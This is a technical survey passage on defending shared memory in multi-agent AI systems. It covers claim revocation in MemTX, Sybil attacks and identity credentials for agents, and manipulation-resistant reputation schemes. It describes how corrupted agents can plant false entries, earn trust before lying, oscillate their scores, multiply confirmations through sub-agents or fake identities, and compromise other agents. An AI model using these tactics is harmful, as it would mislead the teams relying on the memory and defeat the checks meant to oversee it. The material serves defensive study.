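A system can reassess claims after admitting them. *MemGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to A-MemGuard, describes a system that stores verification results and any known conflicts with each entry, then uses them later to give risky entries less weight or retire outdated ones. Agents did better with this system than with a single check when each entry was written, though the tests measured performance on ordinary tasks, not resistance to attack.

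Retiring the false entry is only part of the work, because other agents may have used it. MemTX, by some of the same researchers as the benchmark, applies a method from databases. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, separate writing an entry from committing it, which means accepting it as something that other agents may rely on. A new entry starts as a draft and has to pass four checks:

1. **Evidence.** The writer's stated confidence is at least 0.6, or the source has very high authority.
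2. **Validity.** The entry applies at the present time.
3. **Conflict.** If the entry contradicts an existing one, the source with more authority wins. If both have equal authority, the new entry waits for a person to decide. The system rejects an entry if a conflicting one was committed after its writer began work.
4. **Dependencies.** Nothing that the entry derives from is awaiting removal.

MemTX also blocks irreversible actions, such as payments, while certain drafts are awaiting a decision. But agent 1's false "passed" could satisfy all four checks if agent 1 stated high confidence and no other entry mentioned the audit. MemTX helps most after somebody discovers the error.

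#### Which supplier notes have to go

Each entry in MemTX lists the entries it derives from. These links form a derivation graph, which software can follow from a false entry to everything based on it. The software revokes ordinary claims, sets summaries aside until an agent can rebuild them from the remaining sources, and records which actions need to be undone. The table applies these rules to the supplier example, with a few added entries.

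| Entry or action | Recorded as derived from | What happens after the team revokes "passed" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: "The supplier passed its audit" | Audit report | Revoked |
| Agent 5's risk summary: no open safety concerns | Agent 1's entry | Set aside and rebuilt |
| Agent 6: "We approved this supplier" | Risk summary | Revoked |
| An order that the company can still cancel | Approval | Marked for cancellation |
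| A payment that the company cannot recover | Approval | Logged as an effect that the system cannot undo |
| Agent 2's price comparison | Price lists | Kept |
| Agent 4: "Suitable for a five-year contract" | Company accounts only, although agent 4 also relied on "passed" | Kept by mistake |

This procedure reaches the approval and the order, which a filter that hides only revoked entries would miss. But the team has to revoke "passed" explicitly, because replacing an entry with a newer one doesn't start the repair in MemTX. The repair starts only when someone revokes an entry or cancels an unfinished set of writes.

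The repair can also remove too much. MemTX revokes every claim that descends from the false entry, even one supported by other good evidence, and an agent would have to propose that claim again to restore it. A corrupted agent with permission to revoke entries could therefore remove many true claims by revoking a true entry on which they depend. Permission to revoke entries needs at least as much protection as permission to write them.

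Where the repair should start depends on how agent 1 became corrupted. If it misread the report, revoking its entry is enough. If the supplier doctored the report, the team must remove everything that any agent derived from it. If agent 1 is malicious, all its entries are suspect, including those about other suppliers.

In Li and colleagues' tests, MemTX prevented all harmful irreversible actions in 24 simulated refund cases with each of five language models. None of the eight alternatives did so with every model. On a broader set of 90 cases, MemTX succeeded in 76–96% and ranked first with four of the five models. Li and colleagues designed these cases around the failures that MemTX addresses, which gave it an advantage. They also used a computer to check 5.5 million possible states of a small version of the system and found none in which a recorded descendant of a revoked entry remained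 active.

#### What undeclared derivation leaves behind

That guarantee covers only the links the memory has recorded. Agent 4's entry survives in the example because agent 4 never declared that it had used the audit result. The same problem appeared in one group of MemTX test cases, in which an agent copied private information into a shared summary without declaring its source. Every method failed in all of these cases.

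Agents cannot be relied on to declare their sources. In the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, agents were instructed to name any shared entry that a claim relied on, but Qwen agents proposed 78 claims in the basic scenarios and never named one. In *Agentsensus* (Pan, 2026), simulated story characters could link, revise or delete their memories, but never did so across four memory designs and two models. Pan did not test stronger prompts or incentives, but the result suggests that software should record lineage automatically.

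Software can log which entries an agent retrieved before it wrote something, but not which of them influenced the text. A cautious team could set aside everything an agent wrote after retrieving the false entry. This would include agent 4's recommendation, but probably much honest work too. In the benchmark, Claude agents proposed about three-quarters fewer claims when they could not read the shared memory, so much of a team's work may depend on reading it.

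Merging entries makes it harder to trace a claim to its source. Pan's system combines notes with the same meaning into one record, lists all their authors as owners and keeps only the shortest text. This saves space, but if agents 1, 5 and 6 all write that the supplier passed, the merged record may look as if three agents confirmed it independently. The merge can be reversed only if the memory keeps each original note and its sources.

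The alternative to tracing is to restore the whole memory to an earlier state. *MemTxn* (2026), a different system despite the similar name, does this after a fault. If the supplier team restored its notes to the moment before agent 1 wrote "passed", agent 4's recommendation would disappear even though nobody had recorded where it came from. But the team would also lose every price, delivery record and financial check that the honest agents had added since. Any agent that still had the false result in its own notes or current conversation could also write it back.

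## Stopping one party from posing as many contributors

A rule that counts confirmations, sources or matching replies works only if one party cannot supply several of them under different names. If three agents check each claim and two must confirm it, a party that controls two of the three identities can get any claim accepted. Adding checkers does not solve this if a party can create identities freely, because it needs only f + 1 identities among 2f + 1 checkers. Storage has the same weakness, because the f + 1 matching replies a reader waits for could all come from one machine using f + 1 names.

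Even when checkers are picked at random, an attacker with enough identities will often control most of them. Suppose an open memory has 20 honest contributors and draws three checkers for each claim. An attacker who registers another 20 identities will control at least two of the three checkers half the time. With 80 identities, this rises to 90%.

Computer scientists call posing as many contributors a Sybil attack, after Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). It can take very little effort. In early 2026, the security company Wiz examined the database of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, and found 1.5 million registered agents but only 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per person (*Hacking Moltbook*). Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that he could register a million agents in minutes. Moltbook had a rule of one agent per human, but according to The Decoder, another group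 of researchers found it trivial to bypass. Many of the owners may have had harmless reasons for running several agents, but nobody could tell from a vote on Moltbook how many separate parties had taken part.

### What a stranger can prove about itself

Douceur's argument assumes a network in which participants know each other only through messages. An identity is something like a public key, and anyone can generate as many as they like. The model otherwise favours the defenders, since every message arrives within a limited time and nobody can block anyone else's messages. Without a trusted authority, a participant can learn about a stranger only by testing the stranger or by relying on other participants.

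Two strangers can prove by themselves that they are not one party only by doing something that one party could not do alone. A test therefore has to use up a limited resource. Douceur describes three:

- **Communication:** every identity must reply within a short time.
- **Storage:** every identity must keep a large, unique block of data that cannot be compressed, and produce excerpts on request.
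- **Computation:** every identity must solve its own puzzle within a time limit. Given a random number y, it has to find x and z such that a hash of x, y and z together ends in n zero bits. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, but checking a solution takes a single calculation.

Such tests limit how many participants an attacker can pose as, but the limit rises in proportion to the attacker's resources. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant that the test must admit can pass as ρ participants. An agent operator with a rented data centre may have thousands of times the computing power of one with a laptop.

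All identities also have to take the tests at the same time. If newcomers take them one by one, an attacker can use the same computer to solve the puzzles for any number of identities. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for excerpts of the stored data and expel any identity that fails. But the test data would then permanently fill most of each honest participant's disk.

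#### Why vouching makes matters worse

Participants could share the work of checking identities by accepting anyone for whom q existing members vouch. But an attacker that obtains q identities can use them to vouch for any number of new ones. Douceur shows that this attack is possible if there are at least q corrupted participants, or if F corrupted participants together have the resources of q + F minimally equipped ones.

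An attacker with only one ordinary participant's resources can pass as several participants if the honest ones don't coordinate when they test identities. Suppose 12 honest agents run their own tests at different times and accept any identity that two participants vouch for. The attacker presents one identity to agents 1 and 2, then reuses its resources to present another to agents 3 and 4, and so on until it has six identities, each with two honest vouchers. In general, with C honest agents and q required vouchers, the attacker can obtain C/q identities, rounded down. If each attacker held six identities, a system that could tolerate corruption in a third of its identities would tolerate it in only one eighteenth of the actual parties.

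Vouching is therefore safe only if participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at once, and each identity has more vouchers than the whole system has corrupted participants. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for large networks.

The argument applies when the memory accepts contributors that no trusted party has counted, such as agents from other companies or from the public. It does not apply to the original supplier team, because the company started all six agents and can keep a list of them.

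### Issuing identities and charging for them

According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, a trusted issuer of identities is the only defence that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. The issuer must ensure that nobody gets two identities, but Douceur does not explain how. *Distributed Computing Column 43* notes that even a centralised service such as Amazon is vulnerable unless it can tie accounts to actual people, usually by checking private information such as credit card numbers.

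Some systems implicitly depend on an issuer. For example, a system that allows one identity per internet address relies on the organisations that allocate addresses, and Douceur warns that a change in their practices could undermine the system. Attackers can also steal addresses.

The second family of defences requires a fee or a refundable deposit for each identity. A fee avoids one weakness of resource tests, because an attacker cannot reuse money spent on one identity to buy the next. A deposit works only while it stays locked, because an attacker who can withdraw it can reuse it. A richer party can still obtain more identities under either scheme.

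The necessary price of an identity depends on the admission rule. Suppose a false "passed" would win a supplier a contract worth $100,000 in profit. If the attacker can choose the checkers and needs two confirmations, the attack is unprofitable only if each identity costs more than $50,000. If the memory instead draws three checkers at random from a pool that includes 1,000 honest contributors, the attacker needs about 1,000 identities for an even chance of controlling two of them, so a price of $100 gives similar protection. But every honest contributor has to pay it too, and the attacker can reuse the same identities for many claims. A price of a few cents achieves little. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 446 batch transactions had created almost half of the 32,343 identities that one public registry for agents held on the Ethereum blockchain.

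### Using links between members

The third family assumes that an attacker can invent identities but must still get honest people to trust them. Members form a network in which each link represents a real relationship. False identities can have any number of links to each other, but each link to an honest member, called an attack edge, requires somebody to trust the attacker. If attack edges are rare, only a few links connect even a large group of false identities to the rest of the network.

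Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, in *SybilLimit*, describe two protocols that exploit this. The earlier one, SybilGuard, works as follows:

1. Each member randomly pairs its incoming links with its outgoing links and keeps this pairing. A route that arrives by a given link always leaves by the same one.
2. Each member sends a route of fixed length through the network and registers its public key with the members along the way.
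3. A member accepts a newcomer only if their two routes cross and the newcomer's key is on record at the crossing.

In a well-connected network of n honest members, routes of roughly √n × log n steps will very probably cross. Routes from false identities can reach the honest members only over an attack edge. Because the pairings are fixed, all routes over the same edge merge and differ only in how many steps they have left. Each route has room for one key, so there are fewer false identities per attack edge than steps in a route.

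SybilLimit refines the method. The table compares the two, using simulations with a million honest members for the figures.

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| False identities accepted per attack edge | about 2,000 | about 10 |
| How this number grows with n | at most √n × log n | at most log n |
| Attack edges beyond which the guarantee fails | about 15,000 | about 100,000 |
| Attack edges needed for false identities to outnumber honest ones | about 500 | nearly 100,000 |

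Yu and colleagues prove that no protocol of this type can improve on SybilLimit by more than a factor of log n. But even ten false identities are too many if a claim needs only two confirmations from whoever volunteers. An attacker could pass any claim after one honest member mistakenly trusted it. These protocols limit the attacker's share of a large membership, so they help only if the memory system selects checkers at random or counts votes from all members.

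#### Do real networks behave this way?

SybilGuard and SybilLimit assume that honest networks are fast mixing, meaning that a random walk's position soon reveals almost nothing about where the walk began. Yu and colleagues tested networks from Friendster, LiveJournal and DBLP, a database of computer science publications, and concluded that 10 to 20 steps were enough.

In 2010, Mohaisen, Yun and Kim measured this property directly in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* and found much slower mixing. Walks needed 1,500–2,500 steps on LiveJournal, and between 100 and about 400 on DBLP, YouTube and Facebook, to come reasonably close to the final distribution. These figures are for the worst starting points, but most others also needed more than the 10 or 15 steps used in the SybilLimit experiments. Mohaisen and colleagues add that the earlier tests had removed poorly connected members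 and had not measured how many honest members the protocol rejected. Longer routes would reach more honest members but would also be more likely to cross an attack edge.

Networks with the most meaningful links, such as links between co-authors, tended to mix slowly. A follow-up paper, *Keep your friends close*, concludes that the two properties these defences need, trust and fast mixing, conflict.

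The assumption that attack edges are rare also failed on a large social network. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied more than 660,000 false accounts on Renren, then the largest social network in China. Only about 20% had a link to another false account. The largest connected group had 63,541 false accounts, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9.8 million to ordinary users, or about 155 attack edges per false account. SybilLimit aims to admit no more than about ten false accounts per attack edge, so this group would fall far below its limit. However, a friend request on Renren was a weak sign of trust, and Yu and colleagues had assumed much stronger relationships.

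The false accounts could be detected more reliably by their behaviour than by their position in the network. They sent far more friend requests than real people did, and ordinary users accepted only 26% of them. A simple detector based on these signs recognised 99% of false accounts in a test, and Renren used a version of it to ban about 100,000. But an AI agent could easily slow down to a normal pace, and as Yu and colleagues observe, false identities can behave well until they are ready to attack.

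### Copies, sub-agents and stolen keys

AI agents make the problem harder because nothing physical distinguishes one from another. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung explain in *AI Identity* (2026) that anyone with a model's files, a program image or an access key can copy them without limit, and the copies are cryptographically identical. Nobody can enforce a limit of one running instance unless the identity is tied to a piece of hardware.

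*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes Sybil resistance for agents as an open problem. Systems that limit people to one account use biometrics or social ties, which agents lack. The paper suggests model fingerprints, statements from operators or deposits as possible substitutes, but notes that no current standard guarantees that two agents are distinct. A model fingerprint alone would not be enough, since thousands of unrelated customers may run the same model.

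An agent can also end up counting as several contributors without intending to deceive. Suppose agent 1 in the supplier team starts two sub-agents to help with the audit files, each with its own write access. If agent 1 asks them to check "passed", the entry could collect three confirmations that all trace back to agent 1. Designers of delegation systems recommend that each agent give its sub-agents no more permissions than it has. This limits what a sub-agent may do but not how many sub-agents may vote. A memory should therefore count a sub-agent's confirmation as its parent's, which requires a reliable record of which agent started which. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for tracing such a chain back to the person who began it.

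Shared keys can also make many agents look like one contributor. In one survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared access keys. If one of those agents writes a false entry, the key doesn't identify which one. An attacker who steals keys can use identities that honest parties have already established. On Moltbook, the exposed database contained every agent's key, so anyone who found it could have posted as any agent on the site.

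### What should count as one contributor

Suppose several companies share a memory of supplier records, and an entry marking one supplier as "passed" has four confirmations. They come from agent 1, its two sub-agents and an agent at a second company. All four run on the same model and have read the same audit report. The entry therefore has support from four agents, two operators, one model family and one evidence root (the audit report).

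| What counts as one | What this prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | One agent confirming twice | Copies and sub-agents |
| Operator | One party outvoting others with its own agents | One party behind several companies |
| Model family | Many copies of a model repeating its error | One party that runs several models |
| Evidence root | Many readings of one document | Several false documents from one party |

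Counting operators is the most direct defence against a Sybil attack. Counting model families is a poor substitute, because an attacker can rent models from three developers as easily as from one. But separate operators can honestly repeat the same report, producing what Bara calls epistemic Sybils, so a memory may need to require two evidence roots as well as two operators.

If each operator gets one vote, f is the number of corrupted operators. Three companies can then tolerate one corrupted company, however many agents it runs. This rule doesn't help within a single company, because all its agents would share one vote. The company can instead give one vote to each agent it started itself, as long as agents cannot add to the list of voters.

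### What agent credentials certify

Counting operators requires evidence of who runs each agent. Researchers and companies have proposed many credentials for agents, but they certify different things.

Some identity schemes certify little more than a key or a running program. In Google's A2A protocol, an agent publishes an "Agent Card" that describes its abilities and its operator. The publisher can sign the card, but Otsuka and colleagues stress that no third party checks the claims in it. SPIFFE, an established standard for identifying software, checks properties of a running program before giving it a certificate, but one agent can still run as thousands of programs, each with a valid certificate. In *AgentDID* (2026), a controller creates an agent's keys and registers an identifier, an issuer signs claims about the agent, and other agents test its current state before dealing with it.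 This makes impersonation harder, but a controller can repeat the registration unless the issuer sets a limit.

Other proposals identify the party an agent acts for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes tokens with which a person authorises an agent and can limit what it may do. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) extends a common login standard with a record of who delegated the task, for what purpose and through which chain of agents. A shared memory could use this record to group agents with the same delegator. But the delegator may be another agent, so the memory has to trace the chain back to the first delegator.

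The chain may begin with only an account or a key, as a draft submitted to the IETF (2026), an internet standards body, points out. The draft proposes a signed statement that the chain begins with an identified person, confirmed by biometrics to be live and present. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) also separates human principals from their agents, and warns of swarms of cloned agents that evade reputation systems. It offers a proof of Sybil resistance under stated assumptions. By Douceur's argument, any such proof must assume a trusted issuer or some limit on the attacker's resources.

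One person can back a thousand agents, so the memory must detect when two agents have the same person behind them, not just confirm that each has someone behind it. World, a company that scans people's irises to give each a single digital identity, launched a tool for this in March 2026. According to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, a person can delegate this identity to agents, which can then prove that a unique human backs them without revealing who that person is.

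Protecting contributors' privacy can make it harder to count them. Otsuka and colleagues describe credentials that prevent anyone from linking an agent's appearances in different places. If the credentials also prevented linking within a single memory, one person could confirm a claim twice without detection. A suitable credential would give each person one fixed pseudonym per memory, so that people could be counted without revealing their names.

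Limiting each person to one identity also does not stop people from lending theirs. World offered cryptocurrency to people who had their irises scanned (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). An attacker could similarly pay people to delegate their identities to its agents. Each identity would then have a price, and the credential would have the same limits as a fee.

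#### Who would issue them

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, that no issuer of agent credentials is trusted widely enough for its credentials to be generally useful. They compare the gap to the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. Commercial platforms can identify their own agents, but people who run agents on their own machines have no comparable issuer. An open memory must therefore exclude many honest agents or accept some without a way to tell whether they come from separate parties.

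Withdrawing a credential is also difficult, because without a central service there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check it that it is no longer valid. Current decentralised systems make credentials expire quickly instead, which Reid and colleagues consider a poor fit for long-running agents. A group of companies with a shared supplier memory could avoid much of this by keeping its own list of members, giving each company one vote and checking the list at every write.

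Reid and colleagues also describe a Sybil attack that needs no false identities, in which one agent compromises others and acts through them. Credentials don't protect against this. If the agent uses a doctored audit report to take control of agents at three honest companies, the memory will record three valid confirmations from three separate operators.

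## Weighting contributors by their record

A credential identifies a contributor but does not show whether its entries are true. A shared memory can also record each contributor's past entries and use that record to set how much weight its next entry gets. This weight is the contributor's reputation. Reputation can limit the total damage a corrupted contributor does if somebody eventually learns which of its entries were true, but it cannot stop the first lie from a contributor with a good record.

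### A simple count and the patient attacker

The simplest reputation is a count. If g of a contributor's entries proved true and b proved false, its score is

(g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

A contributor's score is the estimated probability that its next entry is true, starting from the assumption that every rate of truthfulness is equally likely (a uniform prior). A newcomer scores 1/2. After 50 true entries, a contributor scores 51/52, or 98.1%. One lie then lowers the score only to 51/53, or 96.2%.

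The formula assumes that each of a contributor's entries has the same chance of being true, but an attacker can choose when to lie. In the supplier team, agent 1 could file 50 correct notes about addresses and opening hours, then falsely write that the supplier passed its audit. If the memory accepts entries from any contributor that scores at least 90%, it would accept five lies before agent 1's score fell below the threshold, even if somebody exposed each lie immediately.

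Reputation can also give a corrupted contributor more power than it would have in an ordinary vote. If contributors err independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the most accurate vote gives a contributor that is right with probability p a weight of

ln(p / (1 − p))

After 50 true entries, agent 1 has a weight of 3.9. Four honest agents that are each right 70% of the time have a combined weight of 3.4, so agent 1 outvotes all four. Once the lie is discovered, agent 1's weight drops to 3.2 and the four would win the next vote, but the false entry is already in the memory. A rule that required three confirmations out of five would have kept it out. A weighted vote is safe only if corrupted contributors hold less than half of the total weight, and their share of the weight is harder to judge in advance than their number.

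Some systems give older entries less weight. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) describes one example, the beta reputation system, which counts good and bad experiences and applies a forgetting factor to the counts. If each new entry reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, even a long honest record counts for no more than ten entries, and a lie lowers the contributor's score from 91.7% to 83.3%. But 16 true entries bring the score back above 90%, so an attacker can lie, repair its score and lie again. Prost lists this pattern, called strategic oscillation, among the attacks that a later system, TrustGuard, is designed to counter.

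All these calculations depend on somebody finding out which entries were true. If the memory counts an entry as true whenever nobody contradicts it, agent 1's false "passed" will improve its score.

### EigenTrust

A count reflects only what one observer has seen. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, combine the experiences of all members. They designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, where a member, called a peer, can usually tell whether a file it has downloaded is genuine. The algorithm works as follows:

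1. Peer i scores every peer j by the number of good downloads from j minus the number of bad ones. It replaces negative scores with zero.
2. It divides each score by the sum of all its scores. The results, cᵢⱼ, add up to 1, so a peer cannot increase its influence by giving its friends enormous scores.
3. The network has a small set of pre-trusted peers, such as those of its designers. All reputation starts with them. A peer that has no positive scores to give passes its trust to this set too.
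4. In each round, every peer passes on its reputation in proportion to its scores. Peer i's new reputation is

tᵢ = (1 − a) × (sum of cⱼᵢ × tⱼ over all peers j) + a × pᵢ

Here pᵢ is peer i's share of the pre-trusted set, which is zero for most peers, and a is a constant between 0 and 1. The rounds continue until the values hardly change. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, this took fewer than ten rounds.

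#### Why some members must be trusted in advance

The constant a sends part of all reputation back to the pre-trusted peers in every round. To see why this matters, suppose that a group of corrupted peers, none of them pre-trusted, give all their trust to each other. Let T be the group's total reputation once the values settle, and H the trust that honest peers direct to the group in each round. Then

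T = (1 − a)(T + H), so T = H × (1 − a) / a

If a is 10%, the group ends up with nine times the trust that honest peers give it. If a were zero, the group would keep everything it received and eventually hold all the reputation in the network. If no honest peer trusts the group, H and T are both zero, even if the group consists of a million false identities praising each other.

Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted peers "essential" and warn that they must not include any member of a malicious group. A company can meet this condition more easily than an open network can, because it can start with contributors it runs and checks closely.

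In simulations with 63 honest peers, three of them pre-trusted, EigenTrust kept fake files to about 10% of downloads with malicious peers making up as much as 70% of the network. Much of that 10% came from honest peers, which shared bad files by mistake 5% of the time. But the malicious peers in this test always shared fakes and never tried to earn trust first.

Kamvar and colleagues also define a subtler attack, in which one malicious group shares only genuine files and uses its good reputation to recommend a second group that shares fakes. This attack exploits the assumption that peers that provide good files also give honest ratings. In the supplier team, agent 3 could give agent 1 top ratings while writing only accurate delivery records, so nobody would ever catch agent 3 in a false entry.

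### Which reputations can resist false identities

Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that a large class of reputation systems cannot resist Sybil identities. A reputation function takes the network of ratings and gives every member a score. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on who the members are. It is sybilproof if nobody can get a better-placed identity by inventing members and ratings among them. As Prost restates the result, no symmetric reputation function is sybilproof, but some asymmetric ones are.

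The idea of the proof is that an attacker can copy the entire network:

1. The attacker invents a twin for every member and copies every rating, so that the twins rate each other exactly as the members do.
2. The network now consists of two identical halves. A symmetric function must give each member and its twin the same score.
3. Whichever member has the highest score, its twin is tied with it, and the attacker owns the twin.

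The attacker therefore always holds a top-ranked identity, even though no honest member has rated any of the twins. The only symmetric functions that avoid this give everyone the same score, which makes them useless.

An asymmetric function breaks the tie by measuring reputation from a particular starting point, such as the reader or a member the reader trusts. One example treats each rating as a pipe with a limited capacity. A member's reputation is the largest flow that can reach it from the reader. Any flow to the attacker's false identities must first pass through ratings that honest members gave the attacker, so no false identity can score higher than the attacker could alone. *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* takes a similar approach, using a variant of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, that can calculate a separate set of reputations for each user.

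A trusted starting point is necessary to make a reputation system sybilproof, but it is not sufficient. EigenTrust starts from pre-trusted peers, yet Prost's comparison lists it as not sybilproof. An attacker can create one false identity, and the two can give all their trust to each other. With *a* at 10%, the attacker's reputation then settles at 1 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3 times what honest peers contribute to it in each round.

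Even a sybilproof function may not protect a memory that counts confirmations. The definition limits each identity's score but not how many identities can reach it. In the pipe example, an attacker with a reputation of 0.8 can create ten identities that each have 0.8, because the function calculates each flow separately. A rule that accepts any claim with two confirmations from contributors above 0.7 would then accept whatever the attacker submits. To prevent this, all the identities have to share a single flow. Advogato, an older system that Prost describes, calculates trust this way, which limits how many malicious identities it can accept.

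Whether a reputation mechanism can prevent attacks also depends on what counts as a successful one. Seuken and Parkes showed in 2011 that reputation mechanisms with three properties cannot prevent "strongly beneficial" Sybil attacks. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* proves that this result no longer holds under a stricter definition of the attacker's benefit, and proposes a minimal set of requirements for resisting such attacks.

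### What newcomers pay

A contributor with a bad record can abandon its identity and return under a new one. eCampusOntario's *Attacks and Defences* describes this practice, known as whitewashing, as a drawback of pseudonyms that are easy to create. Under the simple count, newcomers score 50%, so any contributor with more false entries than true ones would raise its score by starting again. When new identities are freely available, a system can remove this incentive only by giving newcomers the lowest possible reputation.

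Honest newcomers then suffer for what dishonest ones might do. Friedman and Resnick studied this problem in 2001 using a repeated game in which players can cooperate or cheat and can change their names at will. They found that no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than distrusting all newcomers until they have proved themselves. An entry fee, or a name that is free but can't be replaced, would avoid much of the problem. Friedman and Resnick showed how to create such names with standard cryptography, though this still requires a trusted issuer.

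EigenTrust starts newcomers with a reputation of zero. When several peers offer a file, the software usually picks one with probability proportional to its reputation, but 10% of the time it picks a peer with zero reputation, which gives newcomers some chance to prove themselves. Kamvar and colleagues also tried always choosing the peer with the highest reputation. In a network of 20 honest peers, one peer was on course to supply almost every file it had, and which peer this was changed from run to run. A memory that always prefers its most trusted contributor could likewise come to depend on one agent largely by chance.

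AI agents are newcomers unusually often, because a company may start an agent for a single task or replace its model every few months. In *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026), a model loses its grade whenever its version changes, since the new version may behave differently. Raja notes that this fails when a provider alters a hosted model without changing the version name, because the altered model then keeps the old one's grade.

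Distrusting a contributor can also keep out true information. Suppose agent 1 is new, honest and the only agent that has read the audit report. If it writes that the supplier failed and the memory system gives that entry no weight, the team loses its only warning.

### Limiting the total damage

A system can limit the total harm each contributor does without trying to identify which ones are corrupted. Resnick and Sami's influence limiter (2007) does this for recommendations, and the same method would work for questions with a definite answer that eventually becomes known.

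Suppose the memory estimates the probability that a supplier passed its audit. Let q be the estimate before a contributor's report, and r what it would be if the memory took the report at face value. The contributor has a reputation R, which starts at a small value R₀. The memory moves only part of the way from q to r:

new estimate = (1 − β) × q + β × r, where β is R or 1, whichever is smaller

Once the truth is known, the system calculates the loss of each estimate, which is its squared distance from the truth (1 if the supplier passed, 0 if it failed). It then changes the contributor's reputation by

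β × (loss of q − loss of r)

For example, let R₀ be 0.01 and q be 50%. Agent 1 falsely reports a pass, so r is 100%, but the estimate moves only to 50.5%. When the failed audit is discovered, the loss of q is 0.25 and the loss of r is 1, so agent 1's reputation falls from 0.01 to 0.0025 and its next lie will have even less effect.

Because the loss is a squared distance, a report never harms the estimate by more than it lowers the contributor's reputation. Reputation cannot fall below zero, so the harm a contributor does, minus any help it gives, cannot exceed its starting reputation, R₀. An attacker with n identities can therefore do net damage of at most n × R₀.

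An attacker that helps first can still do more harm later, but only as much as it has previously helped, plus R₀. It cannot earn reputation by agreeing with what the memory already holds, because r then equals q, so it gains none by repeating a claim.

#### What honest contributors lose

The same caution applies to honest newcomers, so the memory discards most of what they report. If every question starts at 50% and a newcomer is always right, its reputation grows by a quarter with each report. Starting from R₀ = 0.01, it needs 21 reports before the memory gives its reports full weight. Reducing R₀ to 0.0001 makes each false identity a hundred times less harmful but raises the number of reports needed to 42.

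Resnick and Sami later proved that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Any system that limits the damage from n false identities to c must discard useful information from each genuine contributor, in an amount at least proportional to log(n/c).

#### The assumptions behind the limit

The influence limiter's guarantee holds only if the number of identities is limited and the truth about each question is known before the contributor's next report. If the truth takes a month to emerge, an attacker can use the same reputation for every entry it writes in that month. A system could prevent this by setting aside part of a contributor's reputation for each entry until that entry is settled. MagMell, Prost's design for scientific publishing, similarly holds reviewers' stakes in escrow.

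The guarantee also measures damage as errors in estimates, not in money. An agent could earn a good reputation on dozens of small questions, then use it to get a false audit result accepted that costs millions. To prevent this, the system would have to weight each loss by what is at stake.

Above all, many entries are never reliably judged right or wrong. Prost simulated MagMell on synthetic data and found that the system could rarely settle criticism, because the evidence to do so was seldom available. The simulation covered scientific papers, but research notes have the same problem. A team that rejects a supplier may never find out whether agent 4 was right about the supplier's finances.

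#### Limits that allow many more identities

DSybil, a 2009 recommendation system by some of the researchers behind SybilLimit, tolerates far more false identities. After a user tries a recommended item and finds it good or bad, DSybil raises or lowers the trust given to those who recommended it. It withholds the increase if the item already had enough support from trusted recommenders, because attackers could otherwise gain trust by endorsing obvious choices.

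The number of bad recommendations that the user follows is at most proportional to

D × log M

where M is the largest number of false identities that vote on any one item. D measures roughly how many honest users with similar taste are needed to cover the good items. Raising M from a thousand to a million only doubles the bound. But the guarantee again assumes that the user learns the truth about each item it tries, and that enough honest users have already judged the good ones. The supplier team has only one reader of the audit report, which is too few.

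In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) observes that many such systems rely on keeping their algorithms secret or avoiding high-stakes uses. He proposes a system in which, even under very pessimistic assumptions, each honest user's worst-case loss provably grows more slowly than the average number of interactions per user and does not depend on the number of users. The loss can still be substantial for a team that makes only a few important decisions.

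### A public registry of agent ratings

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are ledgers that no single operator controls. Any account other than an agent's owner or authorised operator can rate the agent, even if the account has never dealt with it. Xiong and colleagues examined about 155,000 ratings made on three blockchains between the standard's launch in early 2026 and 13 May.

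The registry's built-in summary is an average, and a rating can be almost any number. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating of

(n + 1) × τ − n × m

moves the average to any chosen value τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Limiting ratings to 100 would prevent this attack but not smaller ones. On all three blockchains, the median agent needed only one additional rating of 100 to reach an average of 90.

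To look for Sybil identities, the researchers traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer's account. They flagged reviewers whose money came from a common source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings that came from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
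| Median cost of moving an agent's average past 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

A common source of money does not prove common control, since one exchange or platform may fund many customers' accounts. But some groups behave in ways that are hard to explain without it. On Base, one operator funded 80 reviewer accounts through a contract. Each account gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the accounts then made no further transactions. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers submitted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents.

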